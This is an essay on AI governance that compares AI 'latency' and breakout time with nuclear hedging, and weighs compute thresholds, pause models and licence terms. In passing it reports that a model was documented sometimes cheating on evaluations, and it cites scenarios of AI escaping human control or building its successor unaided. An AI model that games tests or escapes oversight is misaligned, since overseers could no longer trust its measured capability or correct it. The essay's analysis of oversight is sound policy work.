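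Changing how a model is run, without changing its weights, can greatly improve its performance. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public part of ARC, a reasoning benchmark, under the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions from its memory. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed the older material, the score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. An inspector using the official settings would have recorded about a third of the score the same weights could achieve.

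A strong model can also build the scaffold for a weaker one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had various models write scaffolds for the small model GPT-5.4-mini, without retraining it. The scaffolds it wrote for itself helped somewhat, and those written by stronger models helped much more. But the best scaffolds worked partly by exploiting patterns in the test questions, so some of the gain might not carry over to real tasks.

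Longer reasoning had a smaller and less certain effect in TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments instead of waiting, until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or the experiment had finished. It then used computing time 1.38 times as efficiently as at its normal maximum setting, at 53% higher cost. The confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

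Scaffolds may matter less as developers train models to work as agents. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that such training teaches a model to do much of what a scaffold once did, such as recovering from a failed step. But *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports that models trained to reproduce a scaffolded model's results without the scaffold fell short of a scaffolded model of the same size. Larger models, longer reasoning or simpler scaffolds narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it.

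Inspectors would therefore have to test a model with good scaffolds and also find out how much post-training it had received. A model fresh from pre-training might score far below the threshold with most of the gains that take little compute still to come. Company safety policies give inspectors little help with this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy 25% for its explanation of how the company accounted for post-training gains. The company said in the policy that it took the uncertainty into account, but not how large a safety margin it left.

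Tests can also overstate a model's capability. The AI evaluation group METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how it treated some of the test runs. Buntz notes that OpenAI has documented the model sometimes cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. So a score close to a threshold could be misleading in either direction, and a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would have a reason to prefer the lower figure.

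### Where the comparison with plutonium breaks down

Unlike stored plutonium, a permitted AI model can help build its successor by writing training code, generating data and choosing experiments. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training of a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. AI latency could therefore grow faster the more of it a developer had, even if the licence froze the developer's supply of chips.

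If a licensed developer has poor security, a thief could copy its model's weights and get the product of an entire training run. The copy would work equally well anywhere with enough chips to run it, whereas Japan could not easily use the plutonium it holds in Britain. Unlike Japan's plutonium, which creates latency for Japan, stolen weights could create latency for a company or state that no inspector had ever visited.

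The third difference is that a model below the prohibited threshold is already useful. Japan has trouble showing a use for its plutonium, but an AI developer could point to customers for nearly every chip it owned. A requirement to show need, which might restrain Rokkasho, would therefore restrain an AI company much less, and it would be hard to tell hedging from ordinary business.

Separated plutonium is dangerous to handle and worth stealing, but someone must still build a nuclear weapon from it. A useful AI model may already be harmful, so a licence could not assume that everything under the threshold was safe. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a project to protect important systems. Attackers could use the same skill to break in.

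Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that there is a clear line between having a nuclear weapon and not having one, because even an old, crude weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. On their view, a model just under a threshold would be worth nearly as much as one just over it, and a developer might gain little by crossing. They allow that superintelligence could be an exception if it gave its first owner a lasting advantage. A threshold for superintelligence would then be more like the nuclear one, and latency just below it would matter more.

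### Whether AI has a scarce input

Horowitz and Kahn mainly object that nuclear controls depend on material that suppliers can withhold, and that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. They accept that chips come closest. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's advanced chips to China, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. People can also copy knowledge and software without limit.

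The UN board, by contrast, calls computing power excludable, because chips are physical objects that governments can restrict. It says Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so only a few firms would have to cooperate. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the companies that supply computing power would check the notice before granting access. The board says this could support a licensing system, but acknowledges that developers might rent data centres in other countries to escape some of the checks.

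Both sides have a good case, because they are partly looking at different periods. The concentration of chip-making gives governments real influence now, and Horowitz and Kahn agree that export controls can gain time. But neither claim settles the question of latency, because control over chip supply can keep an unlicensed company out but does not limit what a licensed one does with the chips it already has. The licensed company is in a position like that of Japan, which acquired its plutonium lawfully.

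The nuclear comparison can be useful even where it fails. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that drew on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She found that many uses of the comparison did not depend on the two technologies being alike, and that it was also useful to learn which nuclear policies would not work for AI. The material balance is one such policy, because a licensing body that copied it would have precise accounts of chips but almost no information about copied weights or better methods.

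### Europe's case for AI latency

In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) recommend that Europe pursue AI latency, meaning the ability to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis. They argue that Europe cannot afford to compete with the leading American and Chinese developers, citing an estimate that a fully independent European technology industry would take $300 billion and ten years. But if Europe only bought foreign AI, it would have nothing to fall back on if it lost access. They call Japan the clearest example of latency.

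Under the plan, a coalition of willing countries would run a permanent programme to adapt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and to distil them, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The coalition would also pay for shared data and computing power, and train staff in every stage of model-building. Governments would buy some open-source AI and practise switching between suppliers. The members would agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions, so that they would not argue about it after losing access.

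Ward-Jackson and McBride use "latency" differently than a licensing body would. They want Europe to be able to replace a service it has lost, and their AI model would be less capable than the best available, so it might never come near a prohibited threshold. Their plan is still hedging, because governments would build the capability on purpose and hold part of it back. Japan is an awkward precedent, since its plutonium came mainly from a fuel policy that went wrong.

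They also say that AI latency would provide deterrence. It would probably work differently from nuclear deterrence, because Europe would not be threatening to harm anyone. A supplier would gain less by cutting Europe off if Europe could soon replace what it had lost, so Europe would have less reason than a nuclear hedger to keep its intentions unclear.

The engineers and chips would be useful in peacetime, which makes the plan easier to defend than a stock of unused plutonium but would also make it hard to restrict. The shared computing power, data and staff that let Europe build a modest model in an emergency could support a more ambitious one if its governments changed their minds. If a licence applied only to developers working near the threshold, inspectors might have no reason to visit.

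## How quickly an AI developer could cross the threshold

Japan's warning time was the time it would need to build a weapon, less the time others would need to notice. The same test works for a licensed AI developer. If the licence limits training compute, the first part of the answer is a short sum:

training time = operations needed ÷ (chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Suppose a licence forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), a limit proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The developer owns 10,000 H100-class chips, which can each do about 10^15 operations a second. Because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, they run at 40% of that speed in practice (40% utilisation). A training run would then reach the limit in 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

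| Chips | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

(MIRI gives 730 days for 10^24 FLOP on 16 chips, but they would have to run at full speed the whole time.)

The time needed to reach the same limit ranges from five years to seven hours in the table, depending on the developer's computing hardware. Iran's breakout time similarly depended on its centrifuges. The cost would not slow a large company down, since MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars.

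Developers save copies of a model while it trains, so a licensee could get closer still by stopping a lawful run at 90% of the limit, keeping the copy and resuming training later. With 10,000 chips, the remaining 10% would take seven hours.

But a developer that has exceeded the limit does not necessarily have a dangerous model. Because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, MIRI set its limit well below the largest existing models, which it did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. If the danger started there, the last column of the table would matter more, and a developer with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach that level. A low limit therefore leaves time between a violation and a dangerous model, even if the limit is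 easy to break.

### What the sum leaves out

Seven hours is a minimum, because the calculation assumes that the developer has good data, knows how to train the model and succeeds at the first attempt. A real project would take longer, since researchers run smaller experiments first, hardware fails, and a run can go wrong after weeks of work. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum writer, notes that outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three to four months. Developers choose runs that long to get the best model they can, so this doesn't mean that a 10^24 FLOP run would take months.

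Data and methods can matter as much as chips. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public data sets and published training recipes from 2019 to 2025. They worked out how much compute each combination saved in reaching the same performance on a set of fairly easy tests. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient. On those figures, a developer with modern chips but the data and recipes of 2019 would need four months for a training run that now takes three days.

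That experiment used runs of about 10^19 FLOP, a hundred thousand times smaller than the limit in the example, and Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for large models. They also argue that the main benefit of better recipes was to make very large runs possible, because training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory as they grow. Established developers have already dealt with these problems, but a newcomer with the same number of chips would still have to, and would probably be slower than the table suggests.

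Pretraining is also only the first stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining was about equally good. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever works. A developer that broke a pretraining limit would still need reinforcement learning to get the full benefit, which would give others some extra time. The developer could shorten this delay by perfecting its reinforcement learning on permitted models first.

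### How a fixed limit loosens

Researchers allow for improving methods by calculating effective compute:

effective compute = FLOP used × gain in efficiency since a chosen date

If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve as much as a run of 10^24 × *g*^*t* FLOP would have at the start of the limit.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 result of 2.83 times a year, which halves the compute needed for a given capability every eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times, also from a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, collects estimates from three to 60 times.

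| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^24 FLOP run is worth after three years | Time until it equals a 10^26 FLOP run today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10^24 | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10^29 | 1.1 years |

The spread arises partly because progress is hard to measure. The most direct method is to look for a newer model that matches an older one with less training compute, or outperforms it with the same amount. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried both. For models with similar training compute, it estimated yearly improvements of 0.1 to 1.6 units on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

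*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also gives a reason to think that a strict limit would loosen more slowly than these rates suggest. It attributes most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the switch to the transformer design that language models now use and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger training runs, so some of the apparent progress came from developers using more compute, which a low limit would prevent. Patel and Han's results for small models fit this argument, since a gain of 44 times over six years is only about 1.9 times a year, even with the effect of better data included.

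I would not want a regulator to plan on the slow estimates, though, because if they are too optimistic, the limit could become useless before anyone noticed.

 

*The Closing Window* argues that as compute needs fall, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and small clusters that nobody monitors would start to matter. If methods improved threefold each year, a model that takes five years to train on 16 chips today would take about 200 days on the same chips two years from now. If one consumer chip became enough to train a dangerous model, limits on compute would probably stop working altogether.

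### When the pace changes suddenly

It may also be wrong to assume a steady yearly rate. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's internal record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. (Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale, and lower is better on both.) Pachocki wants developers to adopt it as a common measure for safety standards.

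In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted loss against release date for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A developer 0.1 above a prohibited level of loss would have needed four and a half years to reach it at the old rate, but would need less than eight months at the new one.

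The size of the jump is in some doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. The post calls this unlikely but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small.

The forum writer gw accepts that the jump happened but thinks ordinary causes could explain it. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years while its research continued and its computing power grew. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of improvements and a large stock of chips within about six months. gw does not claim to know that this is true, but offers it as the explanation that others must improve on.

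gw's version is hardly more comforting for a licensing body than a real acceleration in research. A developer under a pretraining limit would be in much the same position as OpenAI was, accumulating better methods and more chips while an obstacle kept it from fully using them. If the obstacle disappeared, several years of progress could arrive in months.

A limit on loss would at least not loosen as pretraining methods improved, because better methods lower the loss. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, which according to Lorica sees two problems with limiting pretraining. Developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which would improve their models without crossing the limit. They could also use the waiting time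 to find better training methods, which would let them cross it faster later. Later training stages made OpenAI's models far more capable in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but loss hardly changed.

AI's contribution to research could change the pace again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 METR estimated Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If methods alone improved twice as fast as before, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold.

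Outsiders cannot check that estimate properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A licensing body could demand to see such evidence, but that would not settle every question, because METR saw it and says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

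### Chips that accumulate during a pause

A developer under a training limit can keep buying chips to serve its customers. Its compute overhang, meaning the chips it could switch to training if the limit ended, therefore grows the longer the limit lasts.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips when a pause begins, and training a prohibited model would require 10^26 FLOP, or nine and a half months on those chips. If the developer's computing power doubles every six months, it will have 16 times as much after two years, and the same run will take 18 days. If training methods also improve threefold each year, the run will take two days. The developer will still not have trained a prohibited model, and its best model may be no better than when the pause began.

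These times are again minimums. Research does not speed up in proportion to the number of chips, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others and a single training run becomes harder to manage as it spreads over more machines. A realistic model of a pause has to allow for both limits.

### Gan's model of a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that agree to pause AI development for 36 months. Gan assumes that both stop research into more capable AI but continue safety research, and that one country is six months behind the other. Computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause, but a country needs four times the compute to double its pace of research, so research capacity doubles once a year.

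If the follower secretly resumed its research, it would advance by making its own discoveries and by picking up ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion is fast while the leader is far ahead and fades as the gap closes, so the follower slows down as it catches up. This is why a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

For a follower whose own research runs at a constant speed, Gan gives the catch-up time as:

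catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the follower's speed from diffusion divided by its speed from its own research when the leader stops. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that *u* is about 3.9 and δ about 13%. If the follower waits a year before cheating, its own research is twice as fast, which halves *u* and shortens the catch-up time to about eight months. If it waits two years, the catch-up time is about five months. The full model, in which research also accelerates during the catch-up, gives 8.61 months for a one-year wait and 5.74 months for a two-year wait.

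The gap between the two countries' models stays the same throughout the pause, so an observer who looked only at the models would see no change. A detection rule that was safe at the start can still fail later, because the follower may need less time to overtake. Inspectors who promised to find any cheating within ten months would be in time at the start of the pause. A year later, ten months would be too late, because the follower could overtake in 8.61 months.

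Gan then asks how long both countries would want the agreement. In the example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If one country cheats and its rival finds out in time, the result is an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being found out in time reaches about 32%, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is roughly 2.5.

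The less time there is to catch a cheat, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32%. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At Gan's assumed cost, 1.5 buys an average of 0.056 findings a month.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter cheating | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
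| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

The two sides of the calculation are equal at month 18.9, when the catch-up time is 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

### How much weight the model can bear

Gan calls the inputs illustrative, and the exact date depends heavily on them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. With a one-month delay between finding a violation and restarting research, the agreement would last only until month 14.8. If compute doubled every three months, it would last until month 10.9. The initial 12 months is also an assumption. Gan took it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and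 used it to set the rate of diffusion.

No evidence supports the values that each country is assumed to place on survival and control, as Gan says. The example also uses lower catastrophe risks than the scenario it draws on. With the scenario's risks, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting even after it caught the follower. Its threat to restart would not be believable until month 6.1, and the agreement would last only until month 10.4.

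Deterrence in this sense is also a low standard, because a country that cheated despite a 32% chance of detection would still succeed 68% of the time. To cut the chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause, the countries would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what they are willing to pay for.

The direction of the result is much more robust than the date. Gan tried rivals with more similar computing power, different stakes, and a slower overall pace of AI development. In every case that had a window to begin with, the window shrank as compute grew. This follows from simple arithmetic and would apply to almost any pause that let developers keep adding chips.

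### Licensees under one regime

Two companies under the same licensing body differ from Gan's two countries in several ways, some of which make the problem harder. For example, the companies may be much closer rivals. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. If the two companies are equal in capability, one that secretly advances is ahead at once, and the time to respond depends on how long a lead it needs before the others can't recover. If that lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, the time to respond falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 3.86 months after two years.

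In Gan's model, countries also stop research into more capable AI. A licence that forbids only crossing the threshold lets its holders continue that research below it. Their methods would then improve along with their supply of chips, so they could cross the threshold sooner than in the model.

On the other hand, Gan's date comes from the countries' refusal to pay for more monitoring. A company cannot refuse so easily if inspection is a condition of its licence, and the regulator could charge it for the inspections. The regulator could also order a training run to stop, which might be much quicker than waiting for a rival to restart research. These advantages depend on governments backing the regulator. A state project, or a company protected by its government, could still refuse to comply, and the regulator would then face something like the problem Gan describes.

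### Detecting a breakout and responding in time

Nuclear inspectors have set figures for at least part of this problem, but an AI licensing body would have to start almost from nothing.

| | Nuclear material | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the prohibited step | One to three weeks to turn plutonium oxide or fresh MOX into weapon parts, if all else is ready | Three days for 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 chips; seven hours on 100,000 |
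| Time to detect it | IAEA goal of one month for unirradiated plutonium | Unknown |
| Time to respond | Unknown, but negotiators wanted a one-year breakout time for Iran | Unknown |

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that meters in a data centre detect a prohibited run within an hour and the regulator needs a day to confirm the finding and cut the power. A run on 10,000 chips would take about 69 hours, leaving the regulator 68 hours of warning. The same run on 100,000 chips would take about seven hours and finish before the regulator could act. Both runs would be too short for monthly inspections to catch.

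Using more chips makes a training run faster but also easier to notice. MIRI says that 100,000 chips training a 10^26 FLOP model are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips training a 10^24 FLOP model. A developer could therefore cross the threshold fastest in data centres that inspectors probably already watch, while a hidden cluster would usually be small and slow. But noticing a licensed developer's chips is not enough to detect a prohibited run, because the developer trains permitted models in the same buildings, and a prohibited run may look like an ordinary one until its total compute passes the limit.

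Gan cites an American assessment of the START treaty, which limited Soviet and American nuclear arms. The assessment separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. For AI, meters could make collecting information very fast. They would help less with judging violations, because officials would have to decide whether an overrun was an accident, a dispute about counting or a breakout. Nobody has tested how quickly a regulator could make that decision about a large company, or how quickly several governments could agree to act against a state.

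A late response could also achieve less than it would in the nuclear case. A state that has diverted plutonium may still need months or years to build a weapon, whereas a developer that has finished pretraining may need only the later training stages and can copy the weights in the meantime. MIRI prefers limits on compute to limits on capability partly because a regulator can measure a model's capability only after training, when it may be too late to contain the model.

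For a capability threshold, we can't fill in even the first line of the table, the number of operations, because nobody knows how many it would take to train a superintelligence or an AI that could replace human researchers.

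## Licence terms that accept or restrict AI latency

As of early December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union requires an AI developer to get a licence before training a more capable model. Developers have some legal duties to test and report, and they have made promises, but neither government has set a threshold that developers are prohibited from crossing.

The main federal commitments in the United States are voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which officials can examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reports that developers can choose whether to take part. Three months later the framework for these reviews was still not public. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked Trump to release it. Later that September, companies signed the *White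 House Accord on Super Intelligence*, which is also voluntary. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI.) Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord advocated steps like those taken by Anthropic, which lets outside evaluators work inside the company.

The European Union's binding AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53 starts at 10^26 FLOP and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Developers may lawfully exceed both thresholds if they accept these duties.

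Companies also have their own safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company will take if a model has them. A company can set stricter rules than the law requires, but it can also relax them. In November 2026 Anthropic was holding back the general release of new frontier models and had postponed its next pretraining run from November to January at the earliest. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post on these steps, that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments.

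Proposals for going further differ in how much AI latency they would leave. The table lists six possible licence terms, roughly from most permissive to most restrictive.

| Licence term | What it restricts | What a licensee could still build up |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration and inspection | Secrecy | Anything below the threshold, if declared |
| A waiting period | How soon a new model helps to build the next | Chips, data, and methods found with older models |
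| A stated use | Capability without a purpose | Whatever its customers want |
| A minimum breakout time | Models and chips that bring the danger too close | Whatever leaves two to three years |
| Caps on computing and research | Large training runs and new methods | Chips for running existing models |
| Shared visibility | Private research and unmonitored data centres | Great computing power, in view of its rivals |

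### Declaration, inspection and a fast response

The most permissive licence would let a developer hold as much capability below the threshold as it liked, provided it told the regulator and let inspectors in. Anthropic has proposed many of the rules this would need. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company's plan would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests a system that rates and assigns evaluators. The plan also includes authority to block risky models.

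Amodei wants Congress to go further and require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Parekh compares them to bank supervisors. Developers would also have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, not just before releasing it.

These terms would burden developers relatively little and give a regulator information it cannot get from outside. They suit a period when nobody knows where the danger starts, because officials who had watched several models being built would be better able to write stricter rules. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* applies this approach to AI that automates AI research. The government would first specify the thresholds at which such automation is likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed one, the government would give them incentives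 to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

The trouble is speed. A developer that can cross the threshold in hours would have finished long before a 15-day report was due.

A supporter could answer that embedded evaluators would notice the preparations for a run. Staff have to choose the data, test the method in smaller runs and reserve the chips, and an evaluator with an employee's access might see all of this weeks ahead. If the law also required a risk assessment before training, a run without one would be a violation from the start, however little computing it had used. This answer works well for a run that starts from scratch, but less well for a developer that has stopped at 90% of the limit and kept the unfinished model, because resuming a run takes little planning. Even the most permissive licence would therefore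 need a rule about unfinished models.

### A waiting period for new models

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei also proposes slowing each step. A developer that trained a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei tries to distinguish ordinary automation, such as having AI write code to filter data, from an AI model building its successor without any human involvement. He thinks AI may soon be capable of the second and that no company should allow it.

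Suppose a developer finishes a better model every six months. A 60-day wait would keep its newest model out of this research for a third of the time, and a 90-day wait for about half. If AI then helped to cut the interval to three months, a 90-day wait would keep each model out until its successor was almost finished. A fixed wait therefore has more effect as development accelerates, which is when a regulator would most need it. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes an enforced speed limit as a practical way to ban runaway self-improvement.

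Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days, which would cover about 8% of a six-month interval. Safety and security staff can still use the new model during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interprets the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of investor pressure. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from immediately working on the next.

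The statistician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes that AI will escape human control after six more generations of models, so six waits of 14 days would postpone the disaster by 84 days. He wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do. By the same arithmetic, a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would gain a much more useful 12 to 18 months, if nothing else sped up in the meantime.

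That assumption is doubtful. During each wait the developer could buy chips, plan experiments and keep working with its older models, then use the new model on everything it had prepared. A wait would slow a law-abiding developer's approach to the threshold, but it would not lengthen the last step for one that had decided to break the rules. It would at least give inspectors an earlier violation to look for.

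Two of the definitions would also need work. Safety research and capability research often use the same tools, so a developer could label one as the other. It could also get around the word "significantly" by training a series of models, each slightly better than the last, much as a state can move towards a bomb in small steps at inspected plants. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed its wait.

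### Capability with a stated use

A licence could also require developers to show what their capability is for, as Japan's policy requires for its plutonium. The closest AI proposal is an exemption in a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would restrict general AI research but allow safe AI with a specific application, such as self-driving cars. Under a licence like this, a developer might apply to train a model for designing proteins, and the regulator would check that the finished model could do little else.

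This would shift the burden of proof to the developer, because the regulator could ask why it needed to be near the threshold instead of having to show that it was too close.

A developer of general-purpose models could usually cite its customers as evidence of need. If officials still refused such models, the public would lose a great deal, because one general model can do work that would otherwise take hundreds of narrow ones. If officials accepted every commercial use, the rule would restrict almost nothing. Companies could also call officials' judgements about need arbitrary, the complaint that led nuclear suppliers to drop a similar test.

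The rule would work better on models that customers never see. A developer that keeps its best model in-house, mainly to improve its AI, would have to tell the regulator that the model's purpose was to build a stronger one. Officials could allow that for a fixed period, or only for safety work. They could set similar terms for chips. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested moving more of Meta's computing power from research to running models for users. Leicht thinks such limits are easy to measure but also fairly easy to game. For example, a developer could count chips as serving users while collecting the chips' output as training data.

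### A minimum breakout time

A proposal that circulated before President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026 would base its limits on a breakout time, as the Iran deal did. Developers could hold only models and chips that would leave a skilled, well-funded team at least two to three years away from dangerous AI. The proposal counts AI as dangerous if it can fully automate its own improvement or help someone carry out a biological attack.

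Because AI helps build AI, a developer may cover the last fifth of the distance to a dangerous model faster than the fifth before it. A model that is harmless in itself can therefore be too close to a dangerous one to permit.

The regulator could trade one limit against another. For example, permitting a weaker model but twice as many chips might leave the breakout time unchanged. The regulator could also tighten the limits. Suppose the strongest permitted model is Model 8, which is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and someone leaks a method that makes training 20% more efficient. The regulator could order developers to destroy Model 8's weights and make Model 7 the new limit. If someone released an open-weight model above the limit, the regulator would reduce the number of chips each developer could hold.

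The target of two to three years is longer than the one for Iran because the estimates are much less certain. If an estimate is too high by a factor of three, negotiators who aimed for three years would still have one year, while those who aimed for one year would have only four months.

The starting point is the hardest part because the existing models were already too close to full self-improvement, which by the proposal's rough estimate was only one to two years away at the current pace. The proposal suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But the best open-weight models, which nobody can recall, were only six to eight months behind the leaders. Taking every developer back to that level would give a breakout time of about 18 to 32 months. The lower figure falls short of the target, so the regulator would also have to restrict chips.

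Destroying weights is also a weaker measure than it sounds, because inspectors could watch a developer delete its known copies but could not be sure there were no others. Even if there were none, the staff would remember how they trained the model, much as Iran's engineers still know how to build centrifuges. A defender of deletion could reply that retraining takes chips, which inspectors can count, so deletion would gain time if it came with a strict limit on chips.

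A moving limit could also encourage developers to leak methods to hurt a competitor. In the example, the leading developer would lose its best model if the method leaked, so a competitor might be glad to publish such a method. The regulator would have to punish leaks severely enough to outweigh the competitor's gain, and it could not punish a leaker outside its reach.

The main difficulty is that nobody can yet measure the breakout time to a superintelligence, so any figure of two to three years is a judgement, however carefully officials make it. Still, every threshold implies some breakout time, even if nobody has estimated it. A regulator that has to state that time can at least see when its limits have become too loose.

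### Caps on computing and research

The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids that estimate by limiting things an inspector can see. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. The ban's threshold is a tenth of the one at which European duties begin and a hundredth of California's, so the draft would prohibit training that current law does not require developers to report.

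Anyone with more than 16 H100-class chips (16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At 40% utilisation, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the level that requires approval and five years to reach the banned level. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily but could not get much further in a reasonable time.

The draft would also restrict research into better training methods and anything that could defeat the monitoring. MIRI explains that approved runs could use only methods that existed before the agreement. Inspectors would treat any unfamiliar method as evidence of illegal research. Governments would also rely on whistleblowers, intelligence and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

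They dislike banning research but think a limit on computing would fail without a ban, because better methods allow more capability within the same limit, and these gains sometimes come suddenly. They cite one estimate that the transformer design alone cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. After such a gain, a regulator that revised its limit every year could be far behind before the next revision.

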